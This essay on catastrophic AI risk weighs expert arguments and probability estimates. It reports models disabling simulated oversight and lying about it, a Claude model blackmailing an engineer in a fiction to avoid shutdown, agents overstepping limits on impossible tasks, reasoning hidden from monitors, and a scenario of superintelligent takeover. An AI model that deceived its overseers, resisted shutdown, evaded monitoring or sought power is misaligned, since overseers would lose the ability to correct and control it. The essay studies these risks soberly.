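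More capable systems can also fail in ways that their predecessors could not. A model that can't copy itself to another computer will never do so, but that is no evidence of how a successor that can will behave. In a 2024 post, Bengio gave a reason to expect behaviour to change as capability grows. Developers can't write down everything that is unacceptable, so they give a system a goal and an approximate statement of the limits. This causes no trouble when the goal is easy to reach within any reasonable reading of those limits. When the goal is hard, the system has to search for a solution, and it tends to find readings that fit the wording of the limits but violate their intent. A system that is better at searching will find more of them. The incidents two years later fit this account fairly well, since Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst on a task it couldn't complete within the rules.

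Testers can't always make their tests more realistic, either. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies, and none scored high on how well its findings would carry over to real use. They suspect that nobody could responsibly run a high-scoring study of the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether a system would escape has to give it a real chance of escaping.

Engineers usually deal with imperfect tests by releasing a product and fixing it when it fails. Bengio doubts that people will be able to "iterate many times" with a superintelligence that keeps finding loopholes. If a failure is permanent, people can't use what they learned from it to try again.

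### How well control works in late 2026

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control. In laboratory experiments, models had switched off simulated oversight and made false statements about it, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The review also found that AI agents lost track of long tasks and could not work on their own for long.

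That last finding soon became out of date. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described highly autonomous, goal-directed systems as "an imminent concern", citing what it called early signs. The incidents were not a loss of control in the sense used here, because people could stop the models and correct the problem. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the assigned task.

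Alignment methods have since improved. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a failure Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional story to avoid being shut down. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

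Their most interesting result came from training the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, without ever putting the model itself in one. This worked as well as training on dilemmas the model itself faced, and took about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader audit, whereas training on cases like the test had not improved results on audits the model hadn't trained for. This is real progress, because a reliable method would have to teach lessons that carry over to unfamiliar situations.

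Kutasov and colleagues describe a score of zero on these dilemmas as "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations" and call aligning superintelligent models "still an unsolved problem". Anthropic has used the techniques in its released models since Claude Opus 4.5. The security incidents involved later Claude models, so training them not to blackmail people evidently did not also make them careful with other people's computers.

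Alignment research is also getting faster. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of alignment failure, and succeeded with all ten without making the models less capable. But the same page calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and Kutasov and colleagues found that this kind of improvement on a chosen test can fail to carry over.

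Anthropic had a partial remedy for misalignment in Claude Mythos 5 but could not tell from its own tests that the remedy was important. The company trained two versions of the model, one of them with exercises that rewarded it for giving up honestly when a task was impossible. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls removing the exercises a mistake. It writes that its checks before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

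Anthropic later ran its monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied closely. Some would have stopped all three, but another would probably have missed the worst one. Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of a model's thinking now takes place without appearing in its written reasoning. He therefore expects monitoring that relies only on that reasoning and the model's answers to become less effective. He also says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is hard to reconcile with the most optimistic reading of *Teaching Claude Why*, though in both accounts some training carries over and some doesn't.

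Lindsey's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how the models work, but it now prioritizes research that could help within 6 to 18 months. That is a sensible response to present problems. However, a full understanding would be the closest thing in AI to a bridge engineer's calculation of stresses, and it still seems a long way off.

This evidence doesn't support the claim that present methods are failing, since the newest Claude models behave better than Claude Mythos 5 did and Anthropic can partly explain why. But the people developing these methods say they can't vouch for them in situations they haven't tested, let alone for systems smarter than people. So the claim that nobody knows of a reliable method is still true in December 2026, and accepting it doesn't require trusting the pessimists.

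### Whether AI can become safe the way aircraft did

LeCun's comparison with jets has force because no technology comes with a guarantee. Early aircraft designers learned from crashes instead of proving in advance that their machines were safe. Large airliners now have a fatal accident only about once in several million flights. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate before carrying passengers would have taken many millions of flights without a fatal accident, so airlines could not have started if governments had required such evidence first.

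The Space Shuttle shows how poor safety estimates can be when they don't rest on experience. NASA put great effort into estimating the Shuttle's safety by modelling how combinations of parts might fail. The first 24 missions returned safely, which by the 3/n rule showed only that the risk per flight was below about 12%. On the 25th, in 1986, Challenger broke up after launch, killing its crew. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 missions overall.

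AI developers already do something similar to accident investigation. In the routine that Kutasov and colleagues describe, developers form a hypothesis about what causes a bad behaviour, test it by experiment, look for a remedy that also works on cases not covered in training, and watch closely when they apply that remedy to a large model. Anthropic calls the 2026 incidents "valuable warning shots", and its next models took severely harmful actions less than half as often in the rebuilt scenario.

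Bengio's objection about irreversible damage still stands, because people can learn this way only from failures they survive. Uuk and colleagues report other researchers' scale of AI failures, which has three levels: deviation, the mildest; bounded loss of control, which is severe but can be interrupted; and strict loss of control, which is severe and hard to interrupt. People can learn from deviations and usually from bounded failures. Monitoring after release helps much less with strict ones, which Uuk and colleagues warn may be impossible to detect, trace to a cause or recover from.

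If LeCun is right that progress is gradual, small failures should come before large ones. The 2026 incidents give him some support, because the faults behind them were discovered without a catastrophe. Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same faults in earlier models, and it regards the incidents as more serious cases of known problems rather than a new kind of misalignment.

Gradual growth helps only if people notice the small failures and find their causes in time. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning that worried it most in Claude Mythos 5, although it found training that reduces the problem. An air-accident investigator would not be satisfied with knowing only that a fault seems less common in newer aircraft. If Lindsey is right about written reasoning, later failures may also be harder to notice.

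The aviation industry had decades to learn, and the AI industry may have much less time. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it until August, seven months later. Since 2019, the length of task that AI agents can handle has doubled about every seven months on average.

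## From "cannot be ruled out" to a probability

As long as nobody knows a reliable way to control AI, nobody can rule out a catastrophe. That is a weak conclusion, because people can rule out hardly anything about the future. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the comparison with an alien invasion, which nobody can rule out but no government prepares for. Their point is that governments have to choose which speculative threats to worry about.

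The mere possibility of a disaster doesn't help a government decide which precautions to take. If possibility were reason enough, the government would have to take precautions against every disaster anyone could imagine, including disasters that the precautions might cause. A pause in AI research, for example, could conceivably doom humanity by delaying an invention that would have stopped a pandemic. So people who make the uncertainty argument have to claim more than that an AI catastrophe is possible.

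### Possible, plausible and probable

An event is possible if nothing anyone knows excludes it. It is plausible if there is also a coherent account of how it would happen, with some evidence for the steps. It is usually called probable if it is more likely than not, but the uncertainty argument only requires a chance high enough to matter, which for human extinction may be far below one half.

Before the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, some physicists worried that the heat would make nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion and ignite the atmosphere. The worry was plausible because it was based on real physics. Their colleagues then calculated that such a fire would lose heat faster than it produced it, which made it extremely improbable. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a blog post from June 2023, cites the test as a case of people going ahead despite uncertainty. But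 the physicists had a theory that allowed them to do the calculation, and AI researchers have none for machines smarter than people.

Loss of control is more than merely possible. In the usual scenario, developers give a capable system a goal, the system works out that it can't reach the goal if they switch it off, and it resists. Models have switched off simulated oversight in laboratory experiments, which is evidence for parts of this scenario. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded the whole scenario "weakly plausible", which seems about right.

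Bengio makes a related distinction in the FAQ between "unlikely" and "uncertain". When a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are uncertain, he thinks people should work on the details and not dismiss it. Plausibility alone justifies that research, because it takes few resources compared with what is at stake, but it doesn't justify measures that sacrifice large benefits. A government that delays a technology which might cure cancer needs some idea of how much danger it is avoiding. It doesn't need a precise probability, but it needs a reason to think that the chance isn't one in a billion.

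### Bengio's four events

The FAQ contains an attempt to get such a number. Instead of asking people to guess the chance of a catastrophe directly, Bengio asks about four better-defined events that could lead to one:

- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If A happens, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
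- **C:** If A happens, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of self-preservation.
- **D:** If A happens, and then B or C, existing defences will protect people from catastrophe.

All four assume no relevant structural change in regulation. "Superhuman" means outperforming people on a vast array of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. If PA, PB, PC and PD are the probabilities of the four events, the probability of a catastrophe is roughly

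PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The product (1 − PB)(1 − PC) is the chance that nobody gives either kind of dangerous instruction, so one minus that product is the chance that somebody gives at least one. D means that the defences work, so the last factor is the chance that they fail.

Here is what the formula gives for three imaginary respondents.

| Respondent | PA | PB | PC | PD | Chance of B or C | Chance of catastrophe |
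|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0975 | about 0.1% |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 3.6% |
| Pessimist | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 30% |

None of them gives an outlandish answer to any single question. The pessimist thinks superhuman AI is four times as likely as the optimist does, a dangerous instruction about eight times as likely, and a failure of the defences ten times as likely. Multiplied together, these differences make the pessimist's estimate of the total risk about 300 times the optimist's. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's study were about as far apart. People can therefore disagree enormously about the total risk even when they differ much less on each question.

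Breaking the risk into parts also makes weak answers easier to find. Event B requires only that someone give the instruction, while D covers whether the attempt succeeds. In 2023, someone told an AI to destroy humanity as a joke. Bengio mentions this case, Chaos-GPT, which did no harm because the AI wasn't competent enough. The optimist's 5% for B therefore looks much too low, unless she expects hardly anyone to have access to such a system. If she raises it to 100% and changes nothing else, her total goes from 0.1% to 1%.

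### Why the pessimist dominates the average

Few people could answer Bengio's four questions with confidence. His advice is to take many sets of answers, for instance from a poll of experts, work out the product for each set, and average the results. For the three respondents, that gives

(0.1% + 3.6% + 30%) / 3 ≈ 11%.

Almost nine tenths of this average comes from the pessimist's estimate. If the optimist lowered her estimate to zero, the average would still be 11%, but if the pessimist halved his, it would fall to about 6%. A probability can't go below zero, so an optimist who becomes a thousand times more confident barely lowers the average any further.

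The order of the steps matters too. Averaging the answers to each question first gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, and putting those into the formula gives

0.5 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.75) × 0.25 ≈ 5.5%.

That is only half as much, because the pessimist is gloomy about all four questions at once. If people's answers to the four questions were unrelated, both methods would give 5.5%. Bengio's order is better if the answers are related because of something about the world, for example if whatever makes superhuman AI easy to build also makes it hard to defend against. If they are related only because of people's temperaments, 5.5% is probably more accurate.

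In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on the future of AI, Bates objects to relying on ordinary averages here. He writes that "means are misleading" when people's uncertainty about such conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude. For the three respondents above, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to high answers, is about 2.4%. Bates's own best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%.

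Bates and Bengio are partly answering different questions. Suppose one of the three respondents is right and nobody can tell which. Then the risk is probably below 4%, as Bates would stress, because two of the three put it there. But someone who has to act without knowing which of them to believe still faces an 11% chance of catastrophe. The weakness of the 11% figure is that it gives the pessimist a third of the weight. If he gets a tenth and the other two split the rest equally, the average is less than 5%.

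### What the formula leaves out

The result isn't a probability of extinction, because the FAQ's definition of catastrophe also includes severe damage to human rights and democracy. A respondent might expect a catastrophe that nearly everyone survives.

In other ways, the formula understates the danger. Event A excludes a system that only the richest companies could afford, though such a company could lose control of it as easily as a midsize one could. It also excludes anything that happens after the ten years. Bengio says elsewhere in the FAQ that an AI could do catastrophic harm without surpassing people in every area, for instance by manipulating or paying people to act for it.

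He also treats B and C as independent, but this makes little difference. For the moderate respondent, the chance of at least one dangerous instruction is 36% if B and C are independent and 20% if they always occur together.

A bigger limitation is that the formula assumes nobody does anything new about the problem. Bengio notes that cutting access a thousandfold would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. That's right when dangerous instructions are rare, but for the pessimist, who puts the probability of at least one at 75%, the reduction would be about 540-fold, assuming that all users are equally likely to give one. If governments respond to the warning and no catastrophe follows, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong.

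Multiplying probabilities also tends to reassure people, because each further step makes the product smaller. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a popular objection that works this way. It holds that people would have to pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, such as building it, automating the whole economy and giving it access to weapons, and that they could stop at any of them. The psychologist Steven Pinker proposes simply not building a doomsday computer. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and switch the machines off, though he has since become more worried.

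Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. A superintelligence could earn money, break into military networks and copy itself, so an AI that gets past one checkpoint is likely to get past the next. They see more hope in people stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence. But that would require people to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023.

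To estimate PD, a respondent has to imagine defending against an AI that is already superhuman and has a dangerous goal. Anyone who pictures today's chatbots will give too high an answer. However, Swoboda and colleagues assume a machine that is better than people at planning, persuasion and practically everything else. The first system to satisfy event A might be much less capable than that, and the ordinary defences might hold.

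### Hinton, Huang and the bus

In the autumn of 2026, Hinton quarrelled publicly about such figures with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Hinton usually puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. His estimate had become news in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger backed Coxon and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

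Huang replied on Ezra Klein's podcast later that month. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," he said, as Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions*. He argued that coming from a scientist didn't make the number scientific, and he called such predictions hurtful because they might scare young people out of going to college. Hinton answered in the Guardian in October that he wasn't predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. He said nobody would get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing.

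Huang is right that no research produced the figure, and Hinton had already said so. Scribner notes that in August Hinton had called estimates like his a "wild guess". At another event, summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". The outcome he attaches to the number also varies, at least in journalists' reports. Fortune described it as extinction within 30 years, Scribner as the collapse of society, and Digital Watch as a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. These outcomes are so different that a real estimate would change from one to the next.

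Hinton does seem to believe in a minimum probability. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *“AI Godfather” Hinton* (2026), he said in the BBC interview that it is silly to say 1% and that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. These remarks are consistent only if he has a reason to exclude low numbers that doesn't help him choose among the high ones. He might have one, since it is often easier to see that a danger is real than to measure it. But he needs to state it, because most of the disagreement begins at 1%.

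If a guess needs evidence before anyone may use it, Huang's own guess does too. In July he had told Axios that talk of AI as the end of humanity was "complete nonsense". That amounts to a probability very near zero, and no research supports it either.

He also says that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong. The best known is Hinton's forecast, about ten years ago, that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The Decoder reports that AI has since spread to nearly every area of radiology, but radiologists are still in short supply. It also reports that Hinton admits he gave too much weight to image analysis. That's a fair reason to distrust him on how technology will change society, which is a large part of any extinction forecast. But Hinton also failed to foresee how soon AI would become this capable, so his record doesn't show that he always exaggerates.

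Many commentators would rather discuss Huang's motives, since he sells more chips if people are optimistic about AI. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes a business professor, Erik Gordon, who thinks Huang is promoting his own financial interests but is also a genuine techno-optimist. Neither his financial interests nor his optimism would make his criticism of the number less correct.

The bus comparison persuades people only because the chance of a crash is put at 10%. Any bus might crash, but people board buses every day because the chance is tiny. A transport authority can estimate that chance from accident records, whereas Hinton got his figure from intuition. He can't rely on the figure in the comparison while denying that it is a prediction. He can argue, though, that the comparison would still hold if his figure were much too high. Most people would refuse a bus with a 1%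 chance of crashing, and probably one with a 0.1% chance. Passengers should therefore still hesitate if he has overestimated the risk a hundredfold, though not if he has overestimated it a millionfold.

Axios observes that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. To the public, it sounds more like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A scientist who means "I don't know, but I'm worried" would mislead fewer people by saying that, though Hinton had been saying roughly that for years and got much less attention.

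### Whether this is Pascal's wager

The 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on the existence of God, because the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong are infinite. Critics of the uncertainty argument say that it has the same form, with extinction in place of hell. The expected loss from a disaster is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss, p × L. If L is infinite, the expected loss is infinite for every p above zero. Evidence about the probability then makes no difference, because a chance of one in a trillion justifies the same sacrifices as a chance of one in two. The reasoning also doesn't favour caution, because someone can always describe a way that caution itself could lead to extinction, and the expected loss from that is infinite too.

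Bengio gives two replies in his July 2024 post. He first argues that the probabilities aren't tiny, citing the surveyed AI researchers' median of 5% and writing that "Probabilities of 5% are not Pascal's wager territory." He also argues that nobody has to treat the loss as infinite, since there are many finite but unacceptable harms on the way to human-level AI.

If the loss is finite, the size of p matters again. A one in a trillion chance of killing all eight billion or so people now alive amounts to less than a hundredth of an expected death, while a 0.1% chance amounts to eight million. This reply doesn't depend on surveys, and it defeats the strict form of the wager. However, it works best if we count only people now alive. If we also count all the generations that extinction would prevent, the loss L becomes so large that even very small probabilities matter.

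The first reply depends on the disputed surveys, but less than it seems to. If the 5% were fifty times too high, the risk would still be one in a thousand. The sceptical panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave about the same figure, and people buy insurance against less likely events. So an ordinary error in the survey wouldn't undermine the reply, though an extraordinary one might. The college graduates who saw the odds of death by lightning cut their estimates nearly a millionfold, which would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. If AI researchers' intuitions were as easily changed, their answers couldn't show that the risk is too likely to be compared to Pascal's wager.

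Bengio therefore needs his account of how AI could cause a catastrophe more than the 5%. He does point to "serious arguments supported in the scientific literature", and that is the better defence. No observation could change Pascal's calculation, so someone who changes their mind about AI risk in response to evidence isn't making Pascal's wager. For example, a proven method of control would sharply lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, and an AI that hid from its developers for a month would raise it.

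Still, he sometimes writes as if the odds hardly mattered. In the same post he says that, given what is at stake, even an improbable catastrophe "should rationally demand our attention". This is reasonable, because giving a risk attention takes little effort. But the same reasoning would not be enough to support his suggestion that a perfectly coordinated humanity should avoid every experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating uncontrolled AI, because he never says how small a risk has to be to count as trivial.

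### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object even to probabilities that aren't tiny. In the subtitle of their 2024 essay, they complain that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". A forecaster can justify a probability with past frequencies, a theory or personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these gives a policymaker a good reason to rely on an estimate of existential risk from AI.

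Estimating a probability from frequencies requires a set of similar cases, and for AI the choice of set largely determines the estimate. Humanity has survived every technology it has invented so far, which suggests a low risk. Bengio prefers to compare AI with a new species. In the FAQ he points out that smarter species can wipe out less smart ones without meaning to, citing other hominids and the more than 900 species that have gone extinct in the last 500 years. That comparison suggests a much higher risk, and no statistical test can show which of the two is right. Theory can't settle the question either, because nobody has an equivalent for AI of the calculation about whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

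That leaves judgment, and nobody can check how good people's judgment about extinction is. Zero catastrophes in n cases rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 3/n. Showing that an estimate of 5% was too high would therefore take about 60 harmless technologies comparable to superintelligence, and there aren't that many. If 5% was too low, humanity might go extinct before anyone could correct the estimate.

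Bengio concedes much of this. In the July 2024 post he says that nobody has quantitative models of how AI and society will develop, so there is no equivalent of climate scientists' simulations. He would trust the 5% only "to some extent", much as he would trust economists' pooled long-term predictions. Asked whether such numbers are enough to drive policy, he answers, "No, not alone". He still thinks they are informative, because experts know a great deal about their field that they can't put into an explicit argument. The comparison with economists is generous, since economists can study past recessions. But he is right that missing numbers don't make the danger go away. A government that ignores a risk because nobody can measure it is in practice estimating it at zero.

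The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), calls for making society more resilient and treating the reduction of uncertainty as a first-rate policy goal. Bengio's FAQ also calls reducing the uncertainty essential and recommends major investment in research to do it. The two sides disagree about drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that interventions that assume superintelligence is hard to control would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

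If estimates of catastrophe are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions aren't needed. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they describe what they see as the median outcome and haven't tried to put probabilities on it. But a median gives little information about the worst cases. If the chance of extinction were 10%, the median outcome would still be that humanity survives, so their forecast and Hinton's could both be right.

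Swoboda and colleagues draw a more radical lesson from the disagreement. They write that Hinton and LeCun assess the risk so differently that at least one set of leading experts must be "*fundamentally* wrong". They then ask how confident anyone should be that humanity can identify, quantify and reduce the danger, and suggest that more drastic steps may be necessary. This doubt is a good reason to distrust every figure, including the 11%. The need for drastic steps doesn't follow as easily, because people who can't measure a danger will also struggle to tell which steps would reduce it.

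Event A has a deadline of June 2033, so people will be able to see who judged it well long before anyone can score a forecast of extinction. PD, the chance that the defences hold, is the hardest input to check, because only the emergency itself would test it fully. Of the three factors that the formula multiplies, the chance that the defences fail is also the one on which the optimist and the pessimist differ most, by a ratio of ten to one.

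## How the argument differs from confident predictions of disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the danger is far greater than Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and Soares is its president. They expect that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky gave the technical case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), as a long numbered list of reasons. In 2025 he and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

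Their prediction applies only if someone builds a superintelligence. They think people can still avoid disaster by not building one, and MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls for delay "for as long as necessary". Yudkowsky doesn't think the alignment problem is insoluble. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

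Yudkowsky claims much more than Bengio does about current methods. Bengio says that nobody can guarantee control. Yudkowsky would settle for a powerful, useful system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that. The objection that bridges don't come with guarantees therefore doesn't answer him, because he isn't asking for a guarantee.

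### Four steps to extinction

The confident mechanism argument starts with how developers train AI. They score a system's outputs, and an automatic procedure adjusts its billions of internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score depends on what the system does, and nobody writes a goal into the system. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, from AI Frontiers, compares this to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight and letting it grow. Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but passing on genes didn't become what people want above all, and they invented contraception.

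Training tends to remove a wrong goal that causes wrong behaviour. But a system that wants something else, and understands that its developers will change it if they find out, can score just as well as a system that wants what they want. This is a reply to the objection, which Yudkowsky and Soares list in *Resources for Chapter 4* on the book's website, that training should remove wrong goals.

This matters only if the system has goals in a strong sense, meaning that it looks for new ways to achieve them in unfamiliar situations. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI authors, questioned whether AI systems would have such goals in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She imagined systems that plan and forecast to make Walmart profitable but would never build nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because they haven't learned to behave that way. Agents have since become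 more persistent than her example suggests, as Anthropic's 2026 incidents showed. But the Claude models in those incidents were pursuing only their assigned tasks, so the incidents are evidence that agents can be determined, not that they have goals of their own.

A confident prediction of disaster also requires that the goals that come out of training be bad for people. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of taste. A liking for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, but once people had the technology, they made Oreos and Doritos. The mismatch between what people liked and what was healthy did little harm until they could get exactly what they liked.

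MIRI concedes in *The problem* (2025) that nobody can predict the specifics of what a superintelligence would do, but denies that this is a reason for optimism, because most of the goals it could have would be very bad for people. Someone with a lottery ticket can likewise be confident of losing without knowing which number will win. But that reasoning works only if training picks goals roughly as a lottery picks numbers. Almost every possible arrangement of coloured dots looks nothing like a face, yet image models trained on photographs almost always produce convincing faces. Grace thinks AI might learn human values about as accurately as these models learn faces.

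Yudkowsky replies in his essay that when a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects it, but nothing similar corrects a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and something else later. Developers can't see whether a goal is right in the way they can see whether a face looks right. This is a good reason to expect values to be harder to teach than faces, but not to be nearly certain that teaching them will fail.

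The goals must also differ enough from human ones, and be long-term enough, to give the system a reason to take over. Grace points out that people's values already differ from one another, so some divergence is presumably tolerable. And a player with a short-term goal, such as winning a timed chess game, shouldn't spend the time gathering resources if that goal is all it cares about.

The confident prediction also requires that a superintelligence with bad goals be able to get its way. Whatever its goal, it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since, as Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". In his example of how it could win, it emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins, and persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins. This starts a process that ends with tiny machines in everyone's bloodstream, which kill everyone at the same moment.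 He expects that a real superintelligence could do at least as well.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, warns against assuming that an AI that outperforms people can do anything physically possible. Developing technology can take laboratories, workers and time, and defenders will have AI too. Yudkowsky answers that superintelligences would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. That may be right, but it's a further prediction about minds nobody has observed.

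Finally, a confident prediction of disaster requires that people have no chance to learn from a fatal mistake. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try", when a system is first capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He thinks people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. They can experiment on weaker systems, but he expects many problems to appear only in stronger ones, perhaps several at once after a sudden gain in ability. He also thinks careful developers can't prevent disaster by refusing to build such a system, because five others would be able to build one within two years. This step fails if dangerous faults show up early enough for people to survive them, or if governments can delay such systems for long enough.

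Disaster is the expected outcome only if all four steps are very likely. If each step has the same probability once the earlier ones have happened, that probability must be above 84% for disaster to be more likely than not (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5), and nearly 99% for disaster to be 95% likely. The title of Kraus's review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), is therefore a serious criticism, because even moderate doubt about three steps would make disaster much less likely.

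### Whether one success is enough

Soares would calculate the risk differently from Carlsmith. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes two kinds of model. In a conjunctive model, such as Carlsmith's, several conditions must all hold for a catastrophe to happen. In a disjunctive model, such as Soares's, any one of several conditions is enough.

The choice can greatly change the estimated probability of disaster. Suppose four things might go right, each with an independent 50% chance. If any one of them would save humanity, the probability of disaster is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If humanity needs all four, it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Two people can therefore agree on all four probabilities and still disagree about the risk of disaster as much as a typical survey respondent and Yudkowsky do.

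Which model fits better depends partly on what counts as something going right. A lasting worldwide ban on superintelligence would be enough by itself to save everyone, whereas discovering a way to align superintelligence would be enough only if the leading companies also used it and everyone else was prevented from building a superintelligence without it.

### Two estimates in between

Carlsmith, who worked at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, accepts much of Yudkowsky's story but gives its steps lower probabilities. He breaks the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070, and estimates the probability of each claim assuming that the earlier ones are true.

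| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
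| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the six claims. Yudkowsky and Soares predict only what happens if someone builds the dangerous system, so a fair comparison leaves out the 65% for the first claim. That raises the original 5% to about 8%, still far from certainty. Carlsmith's systems needn't be superintelligent, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

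Carlsmith puts only a 40% probability on the claim that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones. He thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking may achieve a lot, and that ordinary tests should reveal many problems unless the AI actively deceives people. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith’s “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that figure "much too low".

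Carlsmith puts little trust in the 5%. He says his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% with his mood and what he has been thinking about, and low and high guesses for the six claims give overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%. He also discusses what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so breaking an argument into more claims tends to lower the overall probability. They may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier claims have come true when they judge the later ones. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three claims and again got about 5%, but this is weak evidence because he was trying to keep his answers consistent.

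Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), ask instead how humanity might survive, and describe four ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy people.
- People can reliably detect and disable AI that does have such goals.

Disaster happens only if all four ways of avoiding it fail. If each has a 90% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of disaster is one in 10,000. At 50% each it is about 6%, and at 10% each about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues think that assuming 90% for each is unreasonably confident, and they conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". In one of their examples, someone is 80% sure that AI will never become powerful enough to be a threat. To keep the risk under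 5%, this person must still give at least a 75% chance that one of the last two ways will work if it does.

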